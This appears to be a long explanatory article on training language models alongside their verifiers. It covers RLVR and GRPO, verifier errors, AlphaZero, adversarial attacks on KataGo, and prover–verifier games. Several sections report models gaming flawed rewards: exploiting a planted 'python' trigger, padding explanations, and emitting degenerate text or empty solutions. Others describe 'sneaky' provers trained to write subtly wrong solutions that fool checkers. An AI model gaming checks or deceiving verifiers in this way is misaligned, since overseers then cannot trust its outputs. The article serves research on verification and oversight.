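# Training verifiers alongside the models they check

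## Generators, verifiers and why both are trained

A language model can learn from its own answers if something separates the good ones from the bad. Most methods that rely on this use the same loop. The model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores each one, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The loop then repeats with the updated model. Game-playing programs improved this way before language models did, and the loop is now a standard part of teaching language models mathematics and programming.

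The *generator* is the model that writes the answers. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for what it does, the generator is usually called the policy. The *verifier* judges the answers. It may be a few lines of code that compare an answer with an answer key, a second language model, or the generator itself given a different instruction, which is called *self-verification*. In the simplest setup, only the generator learns. *Co-training* means updating the generator and verifier in the same training run, either at the same time or in turn.

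A verifier can improve on the generator, even when the two are the same model, because checking is often easier than solving. For example, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Variation in Verification* that finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them back together is trivial. Venktesh, Rathee and Anand (2025) point out in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* that some other tasks are easy to solve and hard to verify.

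The *generation–verification gap* measures what the checking is worth. Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of questions correctly when it tries once. Let it try eight times per question, let its verifier pick one of the eight, and it gets 60%. The gap is 20 points. If all the questions were equally hard and the tries independent, at least one of the eight would be right about 98% of the time, so a perfect verifier would have a gap of 58 points. One that picked at random would have none. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give the general definition:

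$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat u_g)]) - J(f)$$

Here $f$ is the generator, $g$ is the verifier and $J$ is the average quality of the answers. The square bracket stands for the generator's answers after filtering or reweighting by the verifier's scores.

A round of training is meant to make the generator produce at the first attempt what it used to produce only after filtering. If the generator imitates the filtered answers well, it gains roughly the gap, and the model in the example moves from 40% towards 60%. There is no gap to gain if all eight answers are identical, because the verifier has nothing to choose between, or if the verifier's scores carry no information. In small models such as Llama-2 7B, for example, Song and colleagues found a gap of zero or less with nearly every method of self-verification they tried on mathematics problems, although the models solved some of the problems.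 A gap that exists at the start may also not survive many rounds.

### Rewards from a rule, and how GRPO uses them

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a rule or a program as the verifier. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open language models. The established practice had been to train a reward model on people's preferences between answers, and to reward the generator with that model's score. The Tulu 3 team put a simple function in the reward model's place, which pays 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. On a grade-school arithmetic problem the function extracts the final number and compares it with the answer key. Training maximises

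$$v(x,y) - \beta\,\text{KL}$$

where $v$ is the payment for answer $y$ to question $x$. The KL term measures how far the generator's behaviour has moved from that of the model it started as, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The answer key is an *anchor*, meaning evidence about correctness that neither generator nor verifier can change.

Tulu 3 used an older learning algorithm that needs an extra network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a method that does without the critic, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the combination of GRPO and verifiable rewards popular. GRPO samples a group of answers to one question and scores each answer against the rest of its group:

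$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the answer's *advantage*. If the verifier accepts only the first of four answers, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The first answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of the word-pieces in the first answer and lowers it for the other three, in proportion to these numbers, with a cap on how much one update may change. If the verifier had accepted three of the four, each accepted answer would have had an advantage of 0.58 and the rejected one −1.73, because rarer results count more. When all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, so the question contributes nothing to the update.

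The same arithmetic can train a verifier. The verifier samples several verdicts on one answer, and each verdict gets a reward of 1 if it matches a trusted label and 0 otherwise. The rewards are then normalised as before.

### What a wrong verifier teaches

A verifier can reject a correct answer, a *false rejection*, or approve a wrong one, a *false acceptance*. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. Programs that compare answers with a key mostly make false rejections; one may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2". Language models acting as judges tend to make false acceptances, and some have approved an answer that consisted of a single colon. On a standard set of competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted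 33.6% of wrong ones.

The two errors have different effects in the group of four. If the verifier wrongly rejects the first answer, the rewards are all zero and the generator learns nothing from that question. If it accepts both the first answer and the second, which is wrong, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages are 1, 1, −1, −1. The correct answer's advantage falls from 1.73 to 1, while the wrong answer's rises from −0.58 to 1, so training reinforces both equally.

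Random errors are less harmful than that suggests. Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers at rate $\rho^+$ and rejects correct ones at rate $\rho^-$, regardless of what else the answers contain. On average, a correct answer then earns $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$ more reward than a wrong one (this is the survey's $J$, unrelated to the average quality above). For the language-model verifier just mentioned, $J$ is about 0.5, so the signal is halved but still favors correct answers. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered the final accuracy of the open model Qwen2.5-7B by less than four points, from 75.85% to 72.02%. Llama-3.1-8B was less robust and collapsed at 30%.

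However, the generator can learn to exploit verifier errors that it can trigger. In a controlled arithmetic experiment from the same survey, researchers rigged a verifier to accept wrong answers that contained the word "python". Final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. When the trigger worked only half the time, the generator did not learn to exploit it.

None of this requires any intention on the generator's part. At first it produces the trigger now and then, by chance. Each time it collects full reward, so the next update makes the trigger more common, and the next batch of answers contains more of it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this process for a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of those that are wrong. If $p$ rises from 50%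 to 80% while $q$ rises from 10% to 50%, the measured reward goes up by 30 points and the share of correct answers falls from 45% to 40%. In general, correctness falls whenever

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

with the dots denoting rates of change: accepted answers are turning wrong faster than rising acceptance can make up for. One of the two forces behind the growth of $q$ gets stronger as $q$ itself grows, so the process can feed itself. It is also invisible from inside. Moya and colleagues prove that if the verifier's verdicts are the only evidence of correctness, the complete training record looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong.

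Observing how a model exploits a flawed reward requires a task where the true reward is available for every answer. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built one from access-control policies, the rules that allow or block a request. Their policies have 124,416 possible inputs, few enough for a program to work out the exact reasons behind every decision. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to explain the decisions, using a reward that checked whether the cited reasons were sufficient but not whether they were all relevant. The model learned to pad its explanations, and a typical late one cited eight features where three were enough. The flawed reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667; training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.871. All ten repeat runs, which used other models and settings,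 showed some damage, though the amount varied a good deal. A second flawed reward, which checked only the final allow-or-block decision, failed less visibly. It reached its maximum almost at once, and 137 of 150 updates then carried no training signal because every answer in the group had the same reward.

A more accurate verifier helps but does not solve the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training against a strong judge that agreed with a reference panel on 92% of verdicts. In medicine, the panel still rejected 15–21% of the criteria for which the generator newly earned credit, though that share did not grow.

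### The case for co-training, and the worry

A *frozen verifier* keeps the same weights while the generator trains. It was trained on earlier answers, often from an older and weaker generator, and better generators make different mistakes. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models judge one another's solutions and found that strong models' errors are much harder to catch. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves or make surface-level errors, whereas a strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, which makes the wrong solution look correct.

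That comparison is between different models, so it only suggests what happens to one model as it improves. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Within a single training run, a frozen verifier that scored partial solutions became less accurate, while one that kept learning from the generator's current answers became more accurate. A verifier can also do extremely well in tests on random errors and still miss the errors its own generator tends to make, so *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) calls for measuring false acceptance on the generator's own mistakes.

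Co-training gives the verifier *on-policy data*, meaning answers sampled from the current generator. *RL Tango* (2025) argues more ambitiously that a fixed verifier limits how far the generator can improve, while two models trained together can each improve the other. This is plausible, but fresh answers aren't enough, because the verifier also needs to learn which of them are correct.

If that information comes from the generator itself, the pair may drift away from the truth together, so that reward rises while real quality falls. This is called *joint drift*. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which the verifier is a vote. The model answers each question 32 times, the most common final answer becomes the *pseudo-label* (a correctness label that the model itself produces), and every answer that agrees with it receives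 a reward. This works well for a while. On two of three training sets, the model matched the best results of training on real answer keys. On the third, a set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. These responses received full reward because their final answers agreed, and nothing in the training objective penalized them.

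Training can still fail even with reliable labels. *V1* (2026), which trains one system to write programs and to compare them, describes a loop in which the generator collapses into submitting empty solutions. The verifier can easily and correctly mark these as wrong, so it receives its full reward.

### Two questions for every case

Methods that train both the generator and the verifier differ in many details. The two that matter most for whether a method can be trusted are where the verifier's labels come from and whether the two roles share weights.

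Labels from a game result, a test suite or an answer key can show that the generator and verifier are both wrong, but a vote among the generator's own answers cannot. If the two share weights, training one also changes the other. This can be an advantage, since practice at judging answers may make the model better at solving problems. But according to *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), an update to a shared model can also raise the generator's reward just by making the verifier accept more answers.

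The choice between one network and two is independent of where the labels come from. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses a single network for both roles and takes its labels from finished games. *RL Tango* uses two separate models and takes its labels from an answer key. The cases that follow run from exact outside labels to labels that the model makes itself. AlphaZero comes first because the rules of the game decide who has won.

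## AlphaZero: policy and value trained together on game results

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves and given only the rules. Its predecessor AlphaGo Zero had done the same for Go alone. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero's training loop, and AlphaZero kept nearly all of it.

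AlphaZero uses one neural network for both policy and value. Given a position $s$, the network outputs a probability for each move, $p$, and a number $v$ that estimates the outcome for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The move probabilities are the policy, or generator. The verifier combines the value estimate with a search procedure and the rules of the game.

### One position, step by step

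Before each move, the program explores possible continuations in a tree search. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in training, and AlphaZero 800. A simulation walks from the current position down the tree until it reaches a position it has not examined before. The network evaluates that position once, and the search adds the resulting $v$ to the running average of every move along the path, flipping the sign for the opponent's moves. At each step of the walk, the search takes the move $a$ with the highest

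$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value found so far after that move, $P$ is the probability the network first gave it, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ controls how much the search explores. The second term favours moves that the policy rates highly and shrinks as the search tries a move more often. The search therefore follows the policy's preferences at first and relies increasingly on the values.

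In a made-up position with three legal moves, the network gives the moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and estimates the position's value at 0.2. For simplicity, $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1, and every position the search reaches is worth 0.1 after the first move, 0.4 after the second and 0 after the third. The first two simulations go to the first move, which then scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 1.41 / 3 = 0.38. The untried second move scores 0.3 × 1.41 = 0.42, so the third simulation goes there and finds the higher value. After 100 simulations, the moves have 17, 81 and 2 visits. The shares of visits are the search's move probabilities, $\pi$ = (0.17, 0.81, 0.02), so the most probable move is now the second instead of the first.

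The program picks its move according to $\pi$, then does the same for the other side, and so on to the end of the game. The rules then give the result $z$, which is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and, in chess and shogi, 0 for a draw. Each position in the game becomes a training example, and training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

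The last term only discourages large weights. If the player to move in the example went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and the update raises $v$. The second term is 1.11 and would fall to its minimum of 0.55 if $p$ matched $\pi$, so the update shifts probability from the first move to the second.

If the player lost instead, the first term is 1.44 and the update lowers $v$, but the second term doesn't change, because the policy learns to match the search whether or not the game was won. The outside evidence in $z$ directly trains only the value estimate. It affects the policy later, when the improved value estimate guides a new search.

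### What does the checking

A single value estimate can be badly wrong, but AlphaZero's search averages hundreds of them. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) argue that the network's errors therefore tend to cancel out. Traditional chess programs assume best play by both sides and pass a single evaluation up the search tree, which can carry the largest error to the top. AlphaZero's search also uses the exact rules of the game to determine the position after each move, and it uses the true result when a simulation reaches the end of a game.

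Search makes the network much stronger. In a tournament at five seconds per move, the final AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, while the same network without search, always playing its most probable move, had 3,055. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, so a lead of 2,130 means winning practically all of them. This difference is the game-playing counterpart of the generation–verification gap. It was this large even though the network alone was already nearly as strong as the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015 (3,144).

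Using one network for both policy and value also helped. Silver and colleagues trained combined and separate networks on the same set of self-play games. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting professional players' moves but better at predicting who would win, and it added about 600 Elo points in play. They attributed the gain partly to faster computation, but mainly to learning both tasks, which they thought pushed the network towards a representation useful for each.

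This loss does not reward a network for grading its own work generously, because only an accurate $v$ lowers it. In Go, one player's +1 is the other's −1, so a network that predicted a win from every position would be exactly right about half the time and off by 2 the other half, for an average squared error of 2. Always predicting 0 would give an average squared error of only 1.

AlphaGo Zero's verifier influences its own labels only when the program resigns. To save computation, the program resigns games that its search evaluates as clearly lost, so its own estimate determines $z$ in those games. It plays 10% of its games to the end regardless, and uses them to set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations are in games it could have won.

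### Why the search stays ahead

Training moves the network's move probabilities $p$ towards the search's probabilities $\pi$, which reduces the search's advantage on the positions in the training data. But the search uses the network, so it improves as the network does. With better move probabilities, it wastes fewer simulations on bad moves, and with better value estimates, it evaluates the positions it reaches more accurately. The next $\pi$ is therefore usually better than the next $p$. If the search never changed, progress would stop once the network had caught up with it.

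Five months before AlphaGo Zero, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) published the same basic idea under the name Expert Iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They call the network the apprentice and the search the expert. The gap between the two limits how much the apprentice can gain in one round, and how much of that it gains depends on how well it imitates the expert.

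Anthony and colleagues' experiments with Hex, a board game about connecting opposite sides of the board, show how search can regain its advantage after a network catches up. They first trained a network to copy a plain tree search that used 10,000 simulations per move. Playing without any search, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, so the gap had closed. They then used the network to guide a new search, which beat the plain one in 97% of games. Using the network halved the search's speed, but this mattered little, since doubling the plain search's simulations had given it a win rate of only 56%.

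Learning to evaluate positions through self-play is much older than AlphaZero. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, developed at IBM in the early 1990s, learned backgammon this way and came close to the level of the best human players. Expert Iteration and AlphaGo Zero added training a policy on the results of their searches, so that each search starts from what earlier ones found.

Renewing the advantage requires computation. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero's training used 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips to play the games and 16 second-generation chips to update the network. Nearly all the chips were used to produce better moves for the network to learn from.

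### Results, and a test that AlphaZero dropped

AlphaGo Zero's first run took three days and 4.9 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 to 11. Master used much the same algorithm but was first trained on human games.

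AlphaZero trained for 9 hours on chess, 12 hours on shogi and 13 days on Go. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi program, and 61% against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. It searched far more selectively than its opponents, examining about 60,000 chess positions per second compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

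AlphaGo Zero tested each new network before using it to generate training games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best previous network and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. The standard error of the win rate over 400 games is 2.5 percentage points, so a network that was only as good as the old one would pass about one time in forty. The test measures policy and value together, and its games are scored by the rules of Go. If an update had made both policy and value worse, the test would probably have kept the new network from generating training games.

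AlphaZero dropped this test and always played with its latest network. Silver and colleagues report that independent training runs still reached similar strength, which suggests that a constant supply of exact game results made the test unnecessary. The test could also only compare a network with an earlier version of itself, so it would have missed any weakness both versions shared.

### Positions that policy, value and search all misjudge

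Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found such a weakness in KataGo, an open-source Go program trained in the AlphaZero style. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they froze KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary also learned in the AlphaZero style, but only from its own moves. To predict its opponent's replies during search, it queried KataGo's network rather than its own, without access to KataGo's weights. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones with more search.

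The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this exploit with a hand-written rule and attacked again. The second adversary exploited a more fundamental weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then capturing the entire ring. KataGo usually fails to detect the danger until it is too late.

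| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None (network only) | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than any human player, and running 10 million takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The last two rates come from only 50 games each. The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

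All the parts of the verifier fail together in these games. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search helps, but it uses the same network to choose which lines to examine and to evaluate them. Averaging those evaluations doesn't cancel the errors, because they are all in the same direction.

The rules score each of these losses correctly. The likely problem is that ordinary self-play rarely produces such games, so the results used for training don't cover these positions. To set up the capture, one side has to play odd moves that would otherwise lose, and a copy of KataGo is unlikely to choose them if it also evaluates them as losing. This differs from joint drift, because KataGo's real strength rose along with its measured strength.

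People can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the adversary's game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The researcher even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

### Attempts to repair it

An obvious remedy is to add the missing positions to training. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack had already begun. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it won none of 50 games against a later network that used only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the retrained KataGo. Using a slightly different version of the attack, it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per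 move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence after much more training and also tested two other defences. Against KataGo's network of May 2024, a new ring attack won 56% of games at 65,536 simulations. Another adversary exploited an unrelated flaw in a slightly earlier network. That network gave away two stones for no benefit and then couldn't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. This second attack won 91% of games at 512 simulations but won less often with more search.

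Their second defence was a nine-round arms race, in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the adversaries it had trained against, but the last adversary, which it had not trained against, won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations. Tseng and colleagues also trained a fresh attacker with less than 5% of the defender's computation. It won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096, so the arms race did make attacks trained with little computation less effective. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

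The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. A retrained adversary still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 simulations. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a hybrid of the two designs, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust but still vulnerable. They conclude that the convolutional design is not the sole cause and consider self-play another likely one, since a program that only plays opponents as strong as itself may never explore certain kinds of position. They suggest, but did not test, training against a varied population of opponents.

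In each case KataGo quickly learned to handle the attacks it had been shown, but it didn't learn the general idea behind them, which a human novice can pick up from a short explanation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go may be an unusually bad case. In some respects, though, Go is unusually favourable to the defender, because the rules are fixed, an attacker can only make legal moves, and KataGo is far better than any human on average. I expect less favourable settings to have blind spots of this kind too, but we can't tell from the Go results alone how common they are.

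### How far the comparison with language models goes

AlphaZero's training loop adapts well to training a model and its verifier together, with filtered answers replacing the moves chosen by search. The argument for fresh, on-policy data also applies. When AlphaZero overrates a move, its search tries that move more often, and the resulting games correct the mistake.

Self-play also keeps the difficulty right automatically, because the opponent improves at the same rate as the player. A fixed set of mathematics problems does not get harder, so fewer of the problems remain useful as the model improves.

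The comparison is weaker for the verifier. Proof-checking programs come close to a perfect referee for formal proofs, but nothing comparable exists for essays or medical advice. A language model's search also differs from AlphaZero's look-ahead. AlphaZero can use the rules of the game to work out exactly which positions a sequence of moves would produce, sometimes as far as the end of the game. A language model can write many continuations of an argument, but no rule determines whether each step is sound or what would happen if someone acted on the conclusion. When a learned judge picks among the continuations, generating more of them also raises the chance that the judge will wrongly approve one.

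Training a language model against a frozen, learned verifier is closer to the attack on KataGo than to AlphaZero's self-play, because one side stays fixed while the other learns whatever works against it. Wang's adversary still had to win under the real rules of Go, whereas a generator only has to get a high score from the verifier.

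## Prover–verifier games: strong solvers trained against a weaker checker

Researchers found KataGo's blind spot by training an opponent against it after its training had ended. A prover–verifier game includes such an opponent during training. The idea comes from interactive proofs in computer science, where a powerful but untrusted *prover* tries to convince a trustworthy *verifier* with little computing power. The prover corresponds to the generator. The verifier can't solve the problem alone, but it may be able to check a good proof.

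*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a method for training neural networks, using yes-or-no questions. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly. The prover is rewarded when the verifier answers "yes", right or wrong, so the two cooperate when the true answer is yes and compete when it is no. If training succeeds, the verifier is *complete*, meaning some prover can always convince it of a true "yes", and *sound*, meaning no prover can convince it of a false one.

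In one test, the verifier must decide whether the plus sign hidden in a small image is blue. It can look at only part of the image, and the prover sends it a message. After training, the prover sends the position of the blue plus if there is one. Otherwise, it sends the position of the most similar patch, which the verifier inspects and rejects.

### Why the order of commitment matters

A player commits when it fixes its strategy, which a neural network does by fixing its weights. Anil and colleagues compared eight games that differ in who commits first and when the players see the question. In six of them, the verifier can end up ignoring the prover.

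If the verifier sees the question before it commits to a strategy, it does best by giving that question's answer regardless of the prover's message. It then wins the game without learning a rule for checking proofs.

If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages. Its loss is −log of the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". When half the true answers are yes and the messages carry no information, the verifier's best estimate is 50%, so the prover's loss is always 0.69. If informative messages instead lead the verifier to assign 90% half the time and 10% the other half, the prover's loss is 0.11 or 2.30, an average of 1.20. The average is higher because the loss rises more at 10% than it falls at 90%.

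If the prover and verifier commit to their strategies simultaneously, a sound and complete protocol is a stable outcome, but so is a useless one in which the prover sends no proofs and the verifier ignores its messages. Neither gains by changing alone, because the verifier would ignore good proofs and the prover's messages contain none to read.

These problems disappear if the verifier commits to its strategy first, before it sees the question. It must then choose a general rule that works even against a prover that exploits any weakness. Anil and colleagues prove that the stable outcomes of this game are exactly the complete and sound protocols.

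Real training only approximates this, because the two networks take turns updating. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the trained verifier and continued to optimise the prover, or the messages themselves, against it. In the image task, at least 99% of the verifier's "yes" answers were still correct. When they ran the same attack on a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover, which always argued for the true answer, none of that verifier's "yes" answers were correct.

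Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) show in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the proof depends on restricting the strategies available to both players. They propose letting the verifier ask follow-up questions, which in theory allows it to check a much larger class of problems. In a test on Python programs, some with inserted bugs, verifiers that could question a stronger model were about 11% more accurate than one trained alone. However, a change to the training procedure also made the lone verifier much more accurate, so some of that advantage may be due to a weak baseline.

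### OpenAI's experiment with grade-school mathematics

At OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Their aim was *legibility*, meaning solutions that people can easily check. They used models from the GPT-4 family, now several generations old, and grade-school word problems with known answers, including 100,000 synthetic ones. The verifier judged whether a written solution was correct. In the main run, its initial training had used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

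One model played both a helpful prover and a "sneaky" one, depending on its instructions. Both were rewarded for convincing solutions, but the helpful prover's had to be correct and the sneaky prover's had to be wrong.

Each of the five rounds began by training a fresh copy of the small model as the verifier, which learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The solutions came from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds, so later verifiers trained on mistakes that had fooled earlier ones. A fresh copy of the prover then trained against the new verifier on a separate half of the problems.

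The reward that worked best compares each solution with others to the same problem. Let $V'$ be the verifier's score minus the average score of the batch:

$$R = \begin{cases} +V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Suppose four solutions score 3, 1, −1 and −3, and only the first is correct. The helpful prover's rewards would be 3, −1, −1 and −1, and the sneaky prover's would be −3, 1, −1 and −1. A correct solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average always gets −1, so the helpful prover has to write solutions that are clear as well as correct.

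The sneaky prover's errors became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from the first round correctly gives Shawna's age as 9 but miscalculates 5 × 9 as 36. One from the third round multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. Its arithmetic is right, so a reader has to go back to the question to see the mistake.

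Errors like these are *hard negatives*, wrong examples that closely resemble right ones. They are useful only if the verifier can't identify them by their style. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness ahead of persuasion by giving a fixed penalty to any solution that didn't fit its prover's role. The two provers then developed distinct styles, which a very small model could tell apart throughout training. A verifier can do well on such data by recognising which prover wrote a solution instead of checking the mathematics. With the better reward, the styles were easy to tell apart in the first round but almost impossible in the last.

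### How much the verifier improved

Kirchner and colleagues judged each round's verifier mainly by how many training steps a new, purely sneaky prover needed to fool it, and this number generally rose from round to round. Two of their three kinds of attack could fool the main verifier until round 4. A verifier ten times larger resisted all three after the initial round, at least within the 8,000 steps allowed. Verifiers from later rounds were also better at picking a correct solution from a set in which half were wrong.

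These tests cover only a few attackers with limited training, and Kirchner and colleagues call them far from complete. KataGo's arms race still left it open to new attacks, which is a reason for caution.

When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a model similar to itself, though they can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

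### Human judges and the cost in accuracy

In the main human test, 75 paid judges had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct, and they made 15,983 judgments. The solutions came from the starting model, the helpful prover and a model trained only to get the right answer.

The last of these became accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), judges made nearly twice as many errors on such solutions as on less optimised ones. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds and ended up as legible as the starting model's but much more accurate.

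Two features of the comparison probably exaggerate the benefit. The 45-second limit disadvantages long solutions, even those a reader could follow with more time. Kirchner and colleagues also acknowledge that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the solutions were less accurate but more legible.

Weaker evidence suggests that people, like the small verifier, found sneaky solutions from later rounds harder to catch. In a pilot with ten judges, accuracy fell in later rounds, but the judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain the drop.

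The helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60% and 80%, respectively.

### Attempts to avoid the cost

Kim and Lee repeated OpenAI's experiment with small open models and found a larger loss of accuracy. Llama-2 7B started at 9.6% on grade-school problems. Training for correctness raised this to 57.0%, but the prover–verifier game raised it to only 22.3%, about a quarter of that gain. Their setup differed from OpenAI's in several ways, including a verifier much closer in size to the prover and a sneaky prover that was given the correct answer.

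They then divided the work between two models, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. The solver is trained only for correctness. The translator rewrites the solver's solutions for the verifier and must keep the same answers, while a sneaky translator writes convincing wrong versions. The combined system scored 56.9%, so the tax almost disappeared.

It is less clear whether the translations are easy to check, because Kim and Lee did no human tests. In one of their examples, a library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many on the next, and the task is to find the total. The final translator calculates that 3 × 42 is 126 and then gives the answer 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator shows the same working but gives the answer 126. The short solution, which Kim and Lee present as an improvement, omits the addition, the only step that separates the right answer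 from the wrong one.

Training can also improve a less demanding form of checkability without reducing accuracy. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) removed the final answer from a model's reasoning and gave the rest to a second model, with and without the original question. If the second model gave the same answer both times, the reasoning counted as sufficient. Training a 3-billion-parameter model for correctness alone reduced sufficiency on 17 of 40 tasks. Adding rewards for sufficiency and for reasoning that affects the answer improved both without reducing accuracy. But this test measures clarity rather than resistance to deception, because a clear but wrong argument also leads a reader to one answer.

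Among existing models, the more accurate ones tend to produce reasoning that is slightly less useful to weaker models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models the first parts of solutions by 12 open models and measured how often they then reached the right answer. The correlation between a model's accuracy and its usefulness was −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh in usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was also among the most accurate, came first, so the trade-off seems avoidable.

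### Harder errors still need labels

In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the adversarial part of the game to train a better verifier instead of a more legible solver. Their sneaky generator rewrites one correct step of a solution as a wrong one, and a critic tries to detect the error. Both start as copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model. Over two rounds, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, rose from 70.8% to 76.8% and then 77.7%. The critic improved despite being the same size as the generator, although it judged single steps and the method differed from OpenAI's in other ways.

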